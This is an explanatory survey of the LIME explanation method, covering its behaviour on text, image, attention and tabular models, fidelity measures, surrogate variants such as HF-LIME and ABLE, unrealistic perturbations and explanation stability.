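For text data, LIME's explanations are linear in the model, so if a model is the sum of two others, each of its LIME weights is the sum of the corresponding weights for those two. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that one can therefore work out the explanation for a forest of decision trees from the explanations for its individual trees.

With a very wide kernel, a word's weight is roughly proportional to the classifier's average output on perturbations that contain the word, minus the mean of these averages over all words in the text. The subtraction matters because the number of deletions varies so much. A perturbation that still contains a given word has probably kept many others too, so simply comparing texts with and without the word would credit it with their effects.

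Mardaoui and Garreau tested a tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". On a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave these three words clearly higher weights than the rest, with "food" the highest. For a long text and a very wide kernel, their formulas give "food" a weight of about 0.7 and the other two about 0.2 each. If the review contains all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, even though all three weights are positive. They are positive because LIME also tests the tree on texts missing several of these words.

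LIME explains linear text models well. Mardaoui and Garreau studied linear models that use TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in a text but rare in the collection it comes from. For these models, LIME's weight for a word is about 1.36 times the word's coefficient times its TF-IDF score. The factor is above 1 because the vector of scores is scaled to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the scores of those that remain. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change the ranking.

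### Images and gradients

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, began with a detector that returns 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright, and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape extends over several superpixels, they get equal weights, even if one contains only a tiny piece of it. When the shape extends over four, with a wide kernel and black as the replacement colour, each gets about 1/8. Hiding any one of the four in the original image would reduce the output from 1 to 0. In the perturbed images, however, hiding a superpixel changes the output only when the other three are visible, which happens one time in eight.

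If the model is linear in the pixels, a superpixel's weight is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's coefficient times the difference between its actual and replacement values. The weight depends on the replacement colour but not on the kernel width. A patch that already has the replacement colour gets zero weight, however large its coefficients are. In one test on handwritten digits, LIME gave zero weight to an all-black patch in a corner where the model's coefficients were among the highest.

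This result suggests comparing LIME with gradient-based methods. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of the network's output, one for each pixel. At the original image, it can be misleading because it may be close to zero when the network is already confident. Integrated gradients therefore averages each pixel's derivative over small steps from a replacement image to the original, then multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. If the network is smooth enough for a linear approximation to work, the sum of these values over a superpixel should be close to LIME's weight for that superpixel.

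Garreau and Mardaoui checked this on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and a collection of larger photographs. They compared the five superpixels that each method ranked highest, dividing the number of superpixels in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists with three superpixels in common score 0.43, and random lists score about 0.05. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer and only 35% accuracy, and 0.71 for a 12-layer network. On the larger photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43 for three well-known deep networks, with Inception the lowest. The two methods are related, but one is a poor substitute for the other on the networks people use in practice. The relationship does not hold at all for a random forest, because its output is constant between sudden jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere while LIME's weights are not.

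C-LIME is a variant of LIME that works directly on continuous values. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that C-LIME gives the same result on average as SmoothGrad if both use the same bell curve to alter the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many randomly altered copies of the input, so C-LIME's weights are average slopes around the target rather than the slope at the target itself.

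### A small attention network

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) extends the analysis to a network with one attention layer that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The network turns each word into a vector, averages the vectors, weighted by attention, and converts the average into a score with a final linear layer. Several copies of this process, called heads, run in parallel, and the network averages their scores.

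Within each head, a word raises or lowers the score by its attention weight times the value that the final layer assigns to its vector. LIME's weight is approximately proportional to this product minus the same product for the placeholder that replaces deleted words, averaged over the heads. Attention weights alone leave out the final layer's value, so a word can have a large attention weight and still have no effect on the score if the final layer maps its vector to zero. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a positive review from evidence against it. In one review, "popular" was the most important word according to the attention weights, but not according to LIME or any of the gradient methods.

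The gradient contains the same product of attention and value, plus a term for how a slight change to the word would shift the attention. LIME's weights have no such term, but they depend on the placeholder, and a word whose effect is similar to the placeholder's gets a weight near zero. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradients both reveal more than attention weights do. Their proof covers only single-layer networks and long texts without repeated words, and they warn that the approximation errors could build up in deeper networks.

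### What a weight means

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves a more general theorem that explains why averages keep appearing. The theorem covers any method whose explanations are linear in the model and change only slightly when the model changes slightly. For continuous models, every weight from such a method is an integral of the model's outputs over the input space, in which some inputs count positively and others negatively. LIME is such a method as long as it doesn't select parts. Its settings determine which inputs count and how much, and the classifier affects the weights only through its outputs.

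A weight of +0.2 therefore means that the output was about 0.2 higher with the part than without it, on average over a particular set of altered inputs. Removing the part from the target input won't necessarily lower the output by 0.2. The change may be zero, as for the young loan applicant, much larger, as for the shape detector, or in the opposite direction, as for "good" in "not good". Anyone who wants to know the effect of one particular change can make that change and run the classifier again.

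The average can still be useful. In the review with "food", "about" and "everything", single deletions would suggest that none of the three words matters, so LIME's average is the better guide to how the tree works. But the average depends on which inputs it is taken over, and a good fit doesn't show which inputs are the right ones. When Burger varied the sampling method for 250 census records, the weights changed without a comparable change in how well the surrogate matched the classifier.

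## How closely do LIME's explanations match the classifier?

Published fidelity scores for LIME range from nearly perfect to worse than a constant guess. The tests use different classifiers and data, but they also use different measures of fidelity and apply them in different regions.

### Ways to measure fidelity

The LIME software computes its weighted *R*² on the same perturbations it used to fit the surrogate, so the score can be too high if there are few perturbations and many parts. *R*² also depends on how much the classifier's outputs vary. If a classifier's probabilities have a variance of 0.0001 and the surrogate's mean squared error is 0.00008, *R*² is only 0.2, although the surrogate is typically off by less than 0.01. If the variance is 0.16 and the mean squared error is 0.016, *R*² is 0.9, although the surrogate is typically off by about 0.13.

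Squared disagreement avoids both problems. It is the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities on fresh inputs:

*D*(*g*, *f*) = average of (*g*(*z*) − *f*(*z*))² over inputs *z* from the evaluation distribution

Burger distinguishes this evaluation distribution from the fitting distribution, which supplies the inputs used to fit the surrogate. The two may differ, and the same surrogate can score well under one evaluation distribution and badly under another. Some researchers report the square root of *D*, the root-mean-square error, because it is on the same scale as the probabilities.

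Burger also connects *D* to the Brier score used in weather forecasting, which penalises a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose the classifier gives an event a probability of 0.8, the surrogate gives it 0.6, and the true chance is 0.8. The average penalty would be 0.16 for the classifier's forecast and 0.20 for the surrogate's. The difference, 0.04, is (0.8 − 0.6)². If the classifier's probabilities are correct, *D* is therefore the average extra penalty for using the surrogate instead of the classifier.

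*D* is an average, so it can be low even when the surrogate is badly wrong in a small region. It can also be low because the classifier's output hardly varies. The fresh inputs may also be unlike any that the classifier will receive in use.

The error at the target input is the difference between the surrogate's and the classifier's probabilities for the prediction the user asked about. A surrogate that returned the classifier's probability for that input no matter what input it was given would have no error there, but all its weights would be zero, so it would explain nothing.

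These measures compare outputs and don't check the weights that the user reads. To check the weights, a researcher can run LIME on a classifier whose important features are already known and count how many appear in the explanation. This works only for classifiers that a person can read, and the count ignores the weights' sizes and signs. For "not good" with equal weighting, LIME lists both words and would get a perfect score, although the weight of "good" has the wrong sign.

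It also matters how the researcher knows which features are important. *LIME-LLM* (2026), which proposes a variant of LIME based on fluent altered texts, uses three text collections in which people had marked the words that justified each label. It treats these words as the correct answer and describes its higher scores as an improvement in fidelity. But the marked words show what people consider relevant, and the classifier may have relied on something else, so the test measures plausibility rather than fidelity. By this standard, an explanation of the husky classifier would score badly for pointing to the snow, even though the classifier relied on it.

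### The size of the region

Almost any surrogate can get a good score if the region is small enough. If the region contains only the target input, infinitely many linear models match the classifier perfectly, and they disagree about every weight. In a slightly larger region, a smooth classifier is nearly linear. The gap between the parabola and its tangent was (*u* − 1)², so halving the distance from the target cuts the error to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. The weights are then well defined, but they describe only tiny changes, such as a few cents of income. A loan applicant who asks whether a higher income would help probably has a larger increase in mind.

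Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured LIME's root-mean-square error at six kernel widths, using fresh inputs from a region sized to match each width. For a neural network trained on diabetes records, the error was 0.018 at a width of 0.1, 0.068 at a width of 1, and 0.465 at a width of 4.

The error can also fall as the region grows. For a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic model) trained on records of liver patients, the error was 0.449 at a width of 0.3 and 0.023 at a width of 4. This is probably because the classifier returns almost the same probability over most of the wider region, so even a constant would match it well.

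No single region size suits every purpose. Burger points out that someone who wants to know how a model treats plausible records needs a different region from someone who wants to explore hypothetical changes. A fidelity score is hard to interpret unless the researcher also states the region.

### The 2016 test on readable classifiers

In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could find features that were known to matter. They took 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, and used 1,600 from each collection to train two readable classifiers to recognise positive reviews. These were a decision tree and a sparse logistic regression, which adds up weights for a small number of words and converts the sum into a probability. Neither used more than ten words for any review. For each remaining review, LIME made 15,000 perturbations and listed ten words. On average,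 its lists contained over 90% of the words that the classifier had used, for both classifiers and both collections.

One method that Ribeiro and colleagues compared with LIME repeatedly removed the word that contributed most to the prediction, until the prediction changed. It did poorly on the decision trees because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged, as with "food", "about" and "everything".

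The test was easy in several ways. If a classifier used only four words for a review, LIME could list those four and six irrelevant ones and still get a perfect score. Both classifiers worked on individual words, so the words in LIME's explanations corresponded exactly to the features the classifiers used. The logistic regression was also already close to linear, which suits LIME best.

An opaque classifier may respond to word order or to combinations of many words, and nobody has a list of the features it uses. High recall on readable models is therefore only a minimum requirement, and a method that meets it may still fail on a deep network.

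Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a test that didn't require readable classifiers. One of the four classifiers was a forest of 1,000 trees that took the average of a review's word embeddings as input. They declared a random quarter of all words untrustworthy, deleted these from each review, and recorded whether the classifier's prediction changed. They then checked whether the surrogate's prediction also changed when they removed the untrustworthy words from the explanation. LIME matched the classifiers better than three other methods, for all four classifiers and both collections of reviews. This is evidence that LIME can be faithful to an opaque model. However, the test only covers whether the predicted class changes after one kind of deletion, and LIME could beat the other methods without matching the classifier closely.

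### Errors near the target input

Burger used his two-moons experiment to test whether a good average score can hide a poor match near the target input. He trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 2,000 points and ran it at every position of a 400-by-400 grid. He then picked 50 target inputs at random from the positions where the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each target input, he drew 3,000 points to fit a logistic regression and another 4,500 to score it.

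He fitted the regression once to the network's class decisions and once to its probabilities. The squared disagreement within 0.3 units of the target input was almost the same, 0.1094 with decisions and 0.1093 with probabilities, even though probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same decision.

The following table groups the evaluation points by their distance from the target input. The fourth column is the share of points multiplied by the squared disagreement.

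| Distance from the target input | Share of points | Squared disagreement | Contribution to the overall figure | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.0047 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.0146 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.0342 | 0.795 |
| All points | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.0535 | 0.742 |

The three contributions add up to 0.0535, which matches Burger's overall figure of 0.0536 apart from rounding. The errors are largest near the target input, but so few points lie there that these errors make up less than a tenth of the total. If the surrogates had been perfect at every point within 0.3 units of the target, the overall figure would have fallen only to about 0.049.

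The last column shows Burger's own measure, Target-Model Skill, which compares the surrogate with a simpler predictor *r*:

Target-Model Skill = 1 − *D*(*g*, *f*) / *D*(*r*, *f*)

A value of 1 means the surrogate matches the classifier exactly, 0 means it is no better than *r*, and a negative value means it is worse. Burger set *r* to a constant, the network's average probability over the points used for the fit. The surrogates' squared error was only about a quarter lower than the constant's near the target inputs, compared with about three quarters lower overall.

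Near the network's boundary, the surrogates were also worse relative to the constant. The larger errors there therefore can't be explained just by the network's output varying more, which would make every predictor less accurate. With a constant as the reference, the measure is almost the same as *R*² on fresh points. One could instead use a surrogate with two features as the reference, to see whether a surrogate with ten is worth the extra reading.

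Burger fitted these surrogates directly to the two coordinates, without running LIME, and gave every point the same weight. LIME's kernel might have reduced the error near the target. In another experiment, he used LIME's own sampling and fitting on 250 census records, with the bins switched off. At the target input, the surrogate's output differed from the classifier's probability by 0.089 on average. When he applied the surrogates to similar real records, 18% of the outputs were below 0 or above 1. These values cannot be probabilities, but a linear model can produce them because its output has no limits.

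### Surrogates that can bend

If a straight line fits badly, one remedy is a surrogate that can bend. HF-LIME, a method by Shrestha and colleagues, builds the surrogate from hinge functions. A hinge function is flat on one side of a threshold and a sloping line on the other, so the surrogate can give a column one slope for low values and a different one for high values. HF-LIME also draws its perturbations directly from a ball around the target input instead of giving distant ones less weight.

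Shrestha and colleagues compared the methods on five data sets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver patients), with three classifiers and six kernel widths. HF-LIME had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 88 of the 90 combinations. On average, its root-mean-square error was 65% lower than LIME's.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the sampling. LEMON, an earlier method, samples from the same kind of ball but keeps the linear surrogate. Its error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. For a network trained on the breast cancer records, at LIME's default kernel width, LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME, 0.228 against 0.287.

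LIME's error in that case was 0.985. A constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, but LIME's error exceeded that in four of the 15 combinations at the default width. Errors this large suggest that LIME fitted its surrogate mostly to inputs outside the ball. This could easily happen if it centred its perturbations on the training average, as the software does by default without bins. The errors therefore probably reflect scoring the surrogate in a region it wasn't fitted to, more than the limits of linear models.

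Shrestha and colleagues consider hinge functions about as readable as a linear model, but a column may have several slopes, and the surrogate may contain products of columns. HF-LIME combines the coefficients that involve the same column. This shortens the explanation, but they measured the fidelity of the surrogate, not of the combined coefficients. Simply adding the coefficients can give the wrong sign. For example, 0.2 · max(0, *x* − 1) − 0.3 · max(0, 1 − *x*) always rises with *x*, by 0.3 per unit below 1 and by 0.2 per unit above it, but its coefficients add up to −0.1.

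Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, start from a decision tree instead. An ordinary tree sends each input either left or right at every question. A neural decision tree replaces this hard switch with a gradual one and then adjusts all the questions together so that the output matches the opaque model more closely. They tested three surrogates on networks with four hidden layers and measured *R*² on perturbations around each input:

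| Data set | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

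The neural tree did best on seven of the eight data sets, with an average *R*² of 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary tree and 0.51 for the linear model. The linear model's scores varied too much for a single figure to describe LIME's fidelity. On the Ames house prices, the linear model beat both trees, presumably because the network was close to linear around most houses. The paper's definition of *R*² doesn't require fresh perturbations, and scoring surrogates on the points used to fit them would favour the more flexible ones.

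The gain comes with some loss of readability. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a user can still follow the path from the first question to the answer, but that path shows only part of the calculation, because every input goes partly down both branches of the neural tree. An ordinary tree counts a value just above a threshold fully as "above", whereas the neural version, with the softness setting from the experiments and values scaled from 0 to 1, initially counts a value 0.1 above the threshold as 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. Repeated explanations of the same input also agreed less. For the digits, their average similarity fell from 0.98 with the linear model to 0.82.

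LIME explains each class separately, and the explanations may seem to contradict one another. *LIMEtree* (2020) instead fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes at once, so the user can read the explanations together.

A large enough tree can also match the classifier exactly on every perturbation. For "not good", four leaves are enough, one for each version of the text, whereas no linear model can match all four. But the number of versions doubles with each added word or superpixel. An image with ten superpixels has 1,024 versions, and one with 50 has more than 10^15. A tree with a leaf for each version would list the classifier's outputs without explaining them. For tables with bins, even the largest tree usually can't match the classifier exactly, because rows that fall into the same bins can get different probabilities.

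### Fitting to the decision boundary

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, keep a surrogate with a straight boundary but change the points used to fit it. If the target input is far from the classifier's decision boundary, nearly all points around it belong to the same class, and many different straight boundaries fit them equally well. Their method therefore looks for points on both sides of the nearest stretch of boundary:

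1. Add a small amount of random noise to the target input to get a nearby point.
2. Change this point as little as possible until the classifier switches to another class.
3. Change the result as little as possible until the classifier switches back.
4. Repeat this for 150 nearby points, and fit a logistic regression to the 150 pairs from steps 2 and 3.

The boundary lies between the two points of each pair. The small changes in steps 2 and 3 are adversarial attacks, which researchers originally developed to fool classifiers.

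Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE, each with a different attack, on six data sets and three types of neural network. The best version had an average *R*² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. A version of ABLE scored highest in 16 of the 18 combinations. The largest gap was for a network trained on forest-cover data, where the best version scored 0.972 and LIME 0.026. On census data with another type of network, LIME scored 0.946 and beat all four versions.

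Khadka and colleagues scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood. For ABLE, they chose a radius of 0.2, in data where each column has a standard deviation of 1, because this radius gave the highest *R*² in a preliminary test. They scored LIME on how closely it matched the networks over a much wider sample. The gap between 0.906 and 0.502 therefore reflects both the method and the region, and the experiment can't separate the two.

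ABLE's explanation is also a list of weights, but they describe which changes would move an input across the nearest stretch of boundary, whereas LIME's describe how the output changes when parts disappear. ABLE's weights can also be harder to read when columns hold categories. The experiments converted categories to numbers, for example by numbering them, so a weight for a mushroom's colour may describe a move up an arbitrary list of colours. LIME would usually use a part such as "the colour is brown", which is easier to understand.

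Three of the four versions need the network's gradients, so they don't work on a random forest or on a system that returns only its outputs. The fourth needs only outputs, and its average *R*² was 0.831.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can also write the explanation, without any surrogate. The user shows it some inputs and the classifier's outputs, and asks which features drove a particular prediction. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Local Explanations for Linear Additive Models* (Menevse, Raza and colleagues, 2027; presented in July 2026) compared such explanations with LIME's. The study used models that add up a contribution from each column, so the correct contributions were known for every prediction.

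The language models didn't consistently recover the correct contributions. They performed comparably when the prompt contained only a few examples, but adding more either didn't help or made the results worse. This is a bad sign, because more examples should make a sum easier to work out. As with the 2016 recall test, success on such simple models would not have shown that the explanations are accurate for opaque ones, but failure is a good reason to doubt the explanations. Readers may not notice the errors, because language models write fluently whether or not they have identified the right columns.

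## What goes wrong when the altered inputs are unrealistic?

LIME explains a classifier using only its outputs on altered inputs, many of which would never occur in practice. Photographs don't normally contain flat-coloured patches, and few reviewers write "movie bad". The classifier still returns a probability for such inputs. Training pushes its outputs towards the right labels on inputs like the training data, but does little to constrain them on other inputs.

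Suppose a classifier receives a tumour's radius and perimeter. Let *u* be the radius and *w* the perimeter divided by 2π. If tumours are nearly round, *u* and *w* are almost equal, so three classifiers that score tumours by *u*, *w* and 2*u* − *w* give nearly the same score to every real tumour and are hard to tell apart on ordinary test data. LIME's explanations do differ if it varies the two measurements independently and without bins. It gives the first classifier a weight for the radius only, the second a weight for the perimeter only, and the third a negative weight for the perimeter. A doctor who reads the third explanation may conclude that tumours with larger perimeters get lower scores, although among real tumours they get higher ones.

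Measuring fidelity on the same kind of perturbations does not reveal the problem, because the three scores are linear and the surrogate would match each of them almost perfectly.

### Images with missing patches

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the results. For a photograph of a flatworm, the network switched to an unrelated class, such as crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, whether they removed the most relevant patches, the least relevant ones or a random selection. Scattered black squares make a photograph look a little like a crossword. Across 10,000 photographs, the network's predictions had little to do with the original content once a quarter of the image was black.

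If the classifier's output depends on the pattern of holes, so do LIME's weights. Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain the same predictions with eight different fill colours. They compared the highest-ranked patches for every pair of colours and found little more agreement than between random lists. They also removed the top-ranked patches to see how quickly the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, LIME's explanation did no better than an explanation of a different network or a random ranking. This test also blacks out patches, so it has the same fault and can't prove that LIME's ranking was as bad as a random one.

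One remedy is to use a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a set of patches and can leave some out. When Jain and colleagues did this, removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the prediction faster than removing the top patches from any other ranking. Another remedy is to retrain ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches blacked out, which also made it possible to tell LIME's explanation from a random one. Neither remedy helps someone who can only query a finished classifier, and retraining produces a different network from the one the user asked about.

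By default, the LIME software fills a hidden patch with that patch's average colour, which is less conspicuous than black but may remove too little. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) give the example of a photograph that a network classifies as a band-aid. They tried eight rules for choosing a flat colour, and LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important patch with any of them. They blame fills that resemble the original patch and outlines that reveal what was there.

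### Unusual and impossible records

An altered record in a table may be unusual (rare in the data but possible) or impossible (breaking a known rule, for example by giving a negative age). Burger measured the two separately.

He began with pairs of columns and compared two ways of adding noise to a record. One added noise to each column independently, and the other gave the noise the same correlation as the data. For a breast-cancer data set, he counted a sample as unusual if it lay farther from the nearest real tumours than 90% of a separate group of real tumours did. For artificial data with a known distribution, he counted a sample as unusual if its density fell in the lowest 10%. About 10% of genuine records therefore count as unusual under either rule.

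| Columns | Correlation | Noise, in standard deviations | Unusual with independent noise | Unusual with correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour radius and perimeter | 0.998 | 0.35 | 66.4% | 11.7% |
| Tumour radius and texture | 0.31 | 0.35 | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Artificial | 0.95 | 0.25 | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Artificial | 0.95 | 0.5 | 38.3% | 1.2% |
| Artificial | 0.95 | 1 | 66.8% | 17.7% |

Independent noise does the most damage when the columns are closely related. It made almost no difference for radius and texture. In the artificial data, smaller changes produced fewer unusual records, so part of the problem comes from sampling too widely.

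Preserving the correlations between columns does not make impossible records less common. Burger took 250 people from a US census data set and made 5,000 altered copies of each, using five columns: age, education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. With independent noise, 72.9% of the copies contained an impossible value, compared with 73.2% with correlated noise. Most of these had a negative capital gain or loss, although the data set records both as zero or more.

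Most people in the data have neither a capital gain nor a capital loss, so both values start at zero. Noise from a bell curve centred on zero is negative half the time. If the noise in the two columns is independent, at least one value becomes negative with probability 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾, or 75%. The observed rates are slightly lower, presumably because some people have a gain or a loss and so start above zero.

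This probability doesn't depend on the size of the noise, so smaller changes would not help. Correlating the noise in the two columns helps only a little. With correlation ρ, the probability becomes ¾ − arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which is still two thirds at ρ = 0.5.

When Burger ran LIME's own sampler, which differs from these two, on six census columns with the bins switched off, only 0.2% of the samples broke a physical limit. The main reason is probably the choice of columns, which were age, working hours and four categories such as occupation, with no capital gains or losses. LIME draws ages and working hours around the training averages, which are far above zero, and it draws categories from those in the data.

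35.9% of LIME's samples counted as unusual, compared with 10.1% of the real records that Burger had set aside. In a further check, 99.9% of LIME's samples contained a fractional age or number of hours, where the data have whole numbers. These fractions are harmless for many classifiers, and the rate of "invalid" samples depends heavily on what one counts as invalid.

### More realistic samples

For tabular data, the simplest remedy is to use real records. Burger drew samples from the 150 training records nearest to each person, and none of these samples broke a physical limit. He scored the surrogates on 50 other real records near each person. The mean squared difference between surrogate and classifier was 0.0064 with resampled neighbours and 0.0172 with LIME's own sampler.

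In another comparison, he shuffled every column among the neighbouring records, which broke up the realistic combinations of values, and the disagreement was still only 0.0066. This suggests that staying close to the person in question mattered more than keeping the columns consistent with one another. The result might be different for columns as closely related as a tumour's radius and perimeter.

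Resampling also requires access to suitable data, and it can't show how the classifier treats a combination of values that no nearby record has. Other methods therefore generate new records that follow the patterns in the data. Knab and colleagues list variants of LIME that do this with mixtures of bell curves, neural networks that compress and reconstruct records, and other generators.

Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, go further and try to keep the altered inputs consistent with cause and effect. They imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 24-year-old who left education after high school. LIME gives the most weight to his education, partly because it compares him with 24-year-olds who have doctorates. Their method, CALIME, infers from the data which columns influence which. It then changes some of the columns that no other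 column influences and recalculates those that depend on them. If age influences education, CALIME changes the applicant's education only when it also changes his age.

On four data sets, CALIME's samples lay closer to real records than LIME's, and its surrogates had a higher *R*². The gain was large for red wines (0.489 to 0.683) but negligible for banknotes (0.657 to 0.661). But Cinquini and Guidotti scored each method on its own samples, so a higher *R*² may only mean that realistic samples are easier to fit. CALIME also takes about ten times as long as LIME, handles only numerical columns, and assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several columns. That assumption is doubtful for loan applicants, whose family background probably affects both their education and their income.

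For images, Lindl and colleagues replace the hidden patches with plausible content from an inpainting network, which fills gaps in photographs. At first, the network sometimes restored the object they wanted to hide. In one photograph, it painted rose hips back in because a few leftover pixels remained at the edge of the patch. Lindl and colleagues therefore also hide a margin of a few pixels around each patch.

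They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal activations on altered and real images. A lower distance means the altered images are more realistic. Their method scored 6.7, and LIME's flat colours scored 30.5. An earlier variant of LIME that used an older inpainting network scored 56.5, so its fills were less realistic than flat colour by this measure.

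The explanations themselves improved much less. Lindl and colleagues cropped each image to the area that the explanation highlighted and checked whether the network still recognised the object. Their score is logarithmic, and lower is better. It rewards small crops that keep a high probability. On 100 images, the best version of their method averaged −1.82, compared with −1.63 for LIME, a difference equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. They tried four margins on the same images, and the widest averaged only −1.69. The method also took about 12 seconds per image instead of four, and its rankings varied slightly more from run to run.

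For text, *LIME-LLM* proposes keeping the words that LIME would keep and using a language model to replace the others so that the sentence stays fluent. Of the 20 samples for each text, half are meant to preserve the predicted class and half to change it. An earlier method used a language model to paraphrase the whole text. This also produces fluent sentences, but a paraphrase may change vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, so a linear model can't separate their effects. The method also gave no valid explanation for 86% of the texts in a hate-speech collection, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

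In a test on 150 texts, the new method ranked the words that people had marked as important higher than LIME did. For film reviews, it scored 0.68 and LIME scored 0.51, where a random ranking scores 0.5. This test measures only plausibility, and it is also somewhat circular here. The method tends to replace words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and the language model selects replacements that it predicts will change the class. The explanation may therefore partly reflect which words the language model weights as important, and these are likely to resemble a person's choices.

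It is hard to say which of these remedies works best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the variants they surveyed, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME.

### When unrealistic inputs are the right ones

Whether samples should be realistic depends on the question being asked. *Position* (2026), which treats explanation as a problem of cause and effect, objects that LIME ignores the causal relations between columns and so captures a classifier's arbitrary behaviour on unrealistic inputs. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) also starts from causality but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It distinguishes a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the program. A person's age and education depend on each other, but anyone can type in any combination, and only the typed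 numbers cause the output. To find out what the program does with one number, one should therefore change it without adjusting the others.

Their argument concerns Shapley values, which give each input a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. In their example, two inputs are both 0 in half the data and both 1 in the other half. The model returns the first input and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide. If the method fills in a missing input with a value that fits the known one, each input gets 0.25, even though the model never uses the second. If it fills in the missing input independently of the known one, the first input correctly gets the full 0.5.

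The same choice arises with LIME. If the samples are all realistic, the two inputs always change together, so regression cannot determine which one the model uses, and a ridge penalty would split the weight equally between them. Only the impossible records, in which one input is 1 and the other 0, show which input the model uses. Similarly, the explanations of the three tumour classifiers differ because the classifiers themselves differ, and the difference would matter if someone mistyped a perimeter.

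Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the question. In one test, they trained a linear model to predict which borrowers would default. They then set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with rankings that ignored the relations between features. This was almost bound to happen, because for a linear model such a ranking orders features by exactly how much the output changes when each one is set to its average.

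In their other test, they used explanations to learn about the world rather than the model. They simulated patients' responses to a drug so that they depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model on the data, and tried to identify those 40 genes by explaining the model. Rankings that accounted for the relations between genes recovered more of the 40. The model had used some genes from groups that vary together and ignored others, so spreading the credit across each group helped.

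A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know how changing one feature would affect the others. Earning a degree, for example, takes years, so it would also change her age and probably her income. Varying education alone shows how the model responds to that feature, but not what would happen to her application if she went back to university. Sampling similar real applicants doesn't show this either, because people with degrees may differ from her in other ways. CALIME tries to infer how the features affect each other.

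Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two ways of filling in missing features agree only if the features are independent. They want researchers to report such assumptions with the explanation. Burger likewise asks researchers who deliberately use hypothetical inputs to say so. A reader who sees only the weights has to trust whoever produced them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, cite evidence that anyone who controls both the model and the explainer can manipulate the explanations.

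## Why can one prediction receive different explanations?

LIME can explain the same prediction differently on two occasions, and another method may explain it differently again. The best-known alternative is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which explains a prediction by the features' Shapley values. Knab and colleagues point out that the person who receives an unstable explanation can't tell where the instability comes from. It may come from the explainer or from the classifier, depending on what differed between the two occasions:

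| What differed | Example | What a changed explanation may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | LIME draws other perturbations | Sampling noise, which is a fault of the explainer |
| Settings | Another number of samples, kernel width, set of bins or image segmentation | Noise if there were too few samples, otherwise usually a different question about the same classifier |
| Input | The applicant is a year older | A real change in the classifier's behaviour, or an artefact of the explainer |
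| Method | SHAP instead of LIME | A different definition of importance, or an error in one of the explanations |

### Measuring stability

Suppose two runs of LIME on the same loan application return these weights:

| | Income | Age | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| Run 2 | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.01 |

The Jaccard index compares the lists of top features by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. If the applicant sees only the two largest weights, run 1 lists income and age, and run 2 lists income and debt. The lists share one feature out of three, so the index is 0.33.

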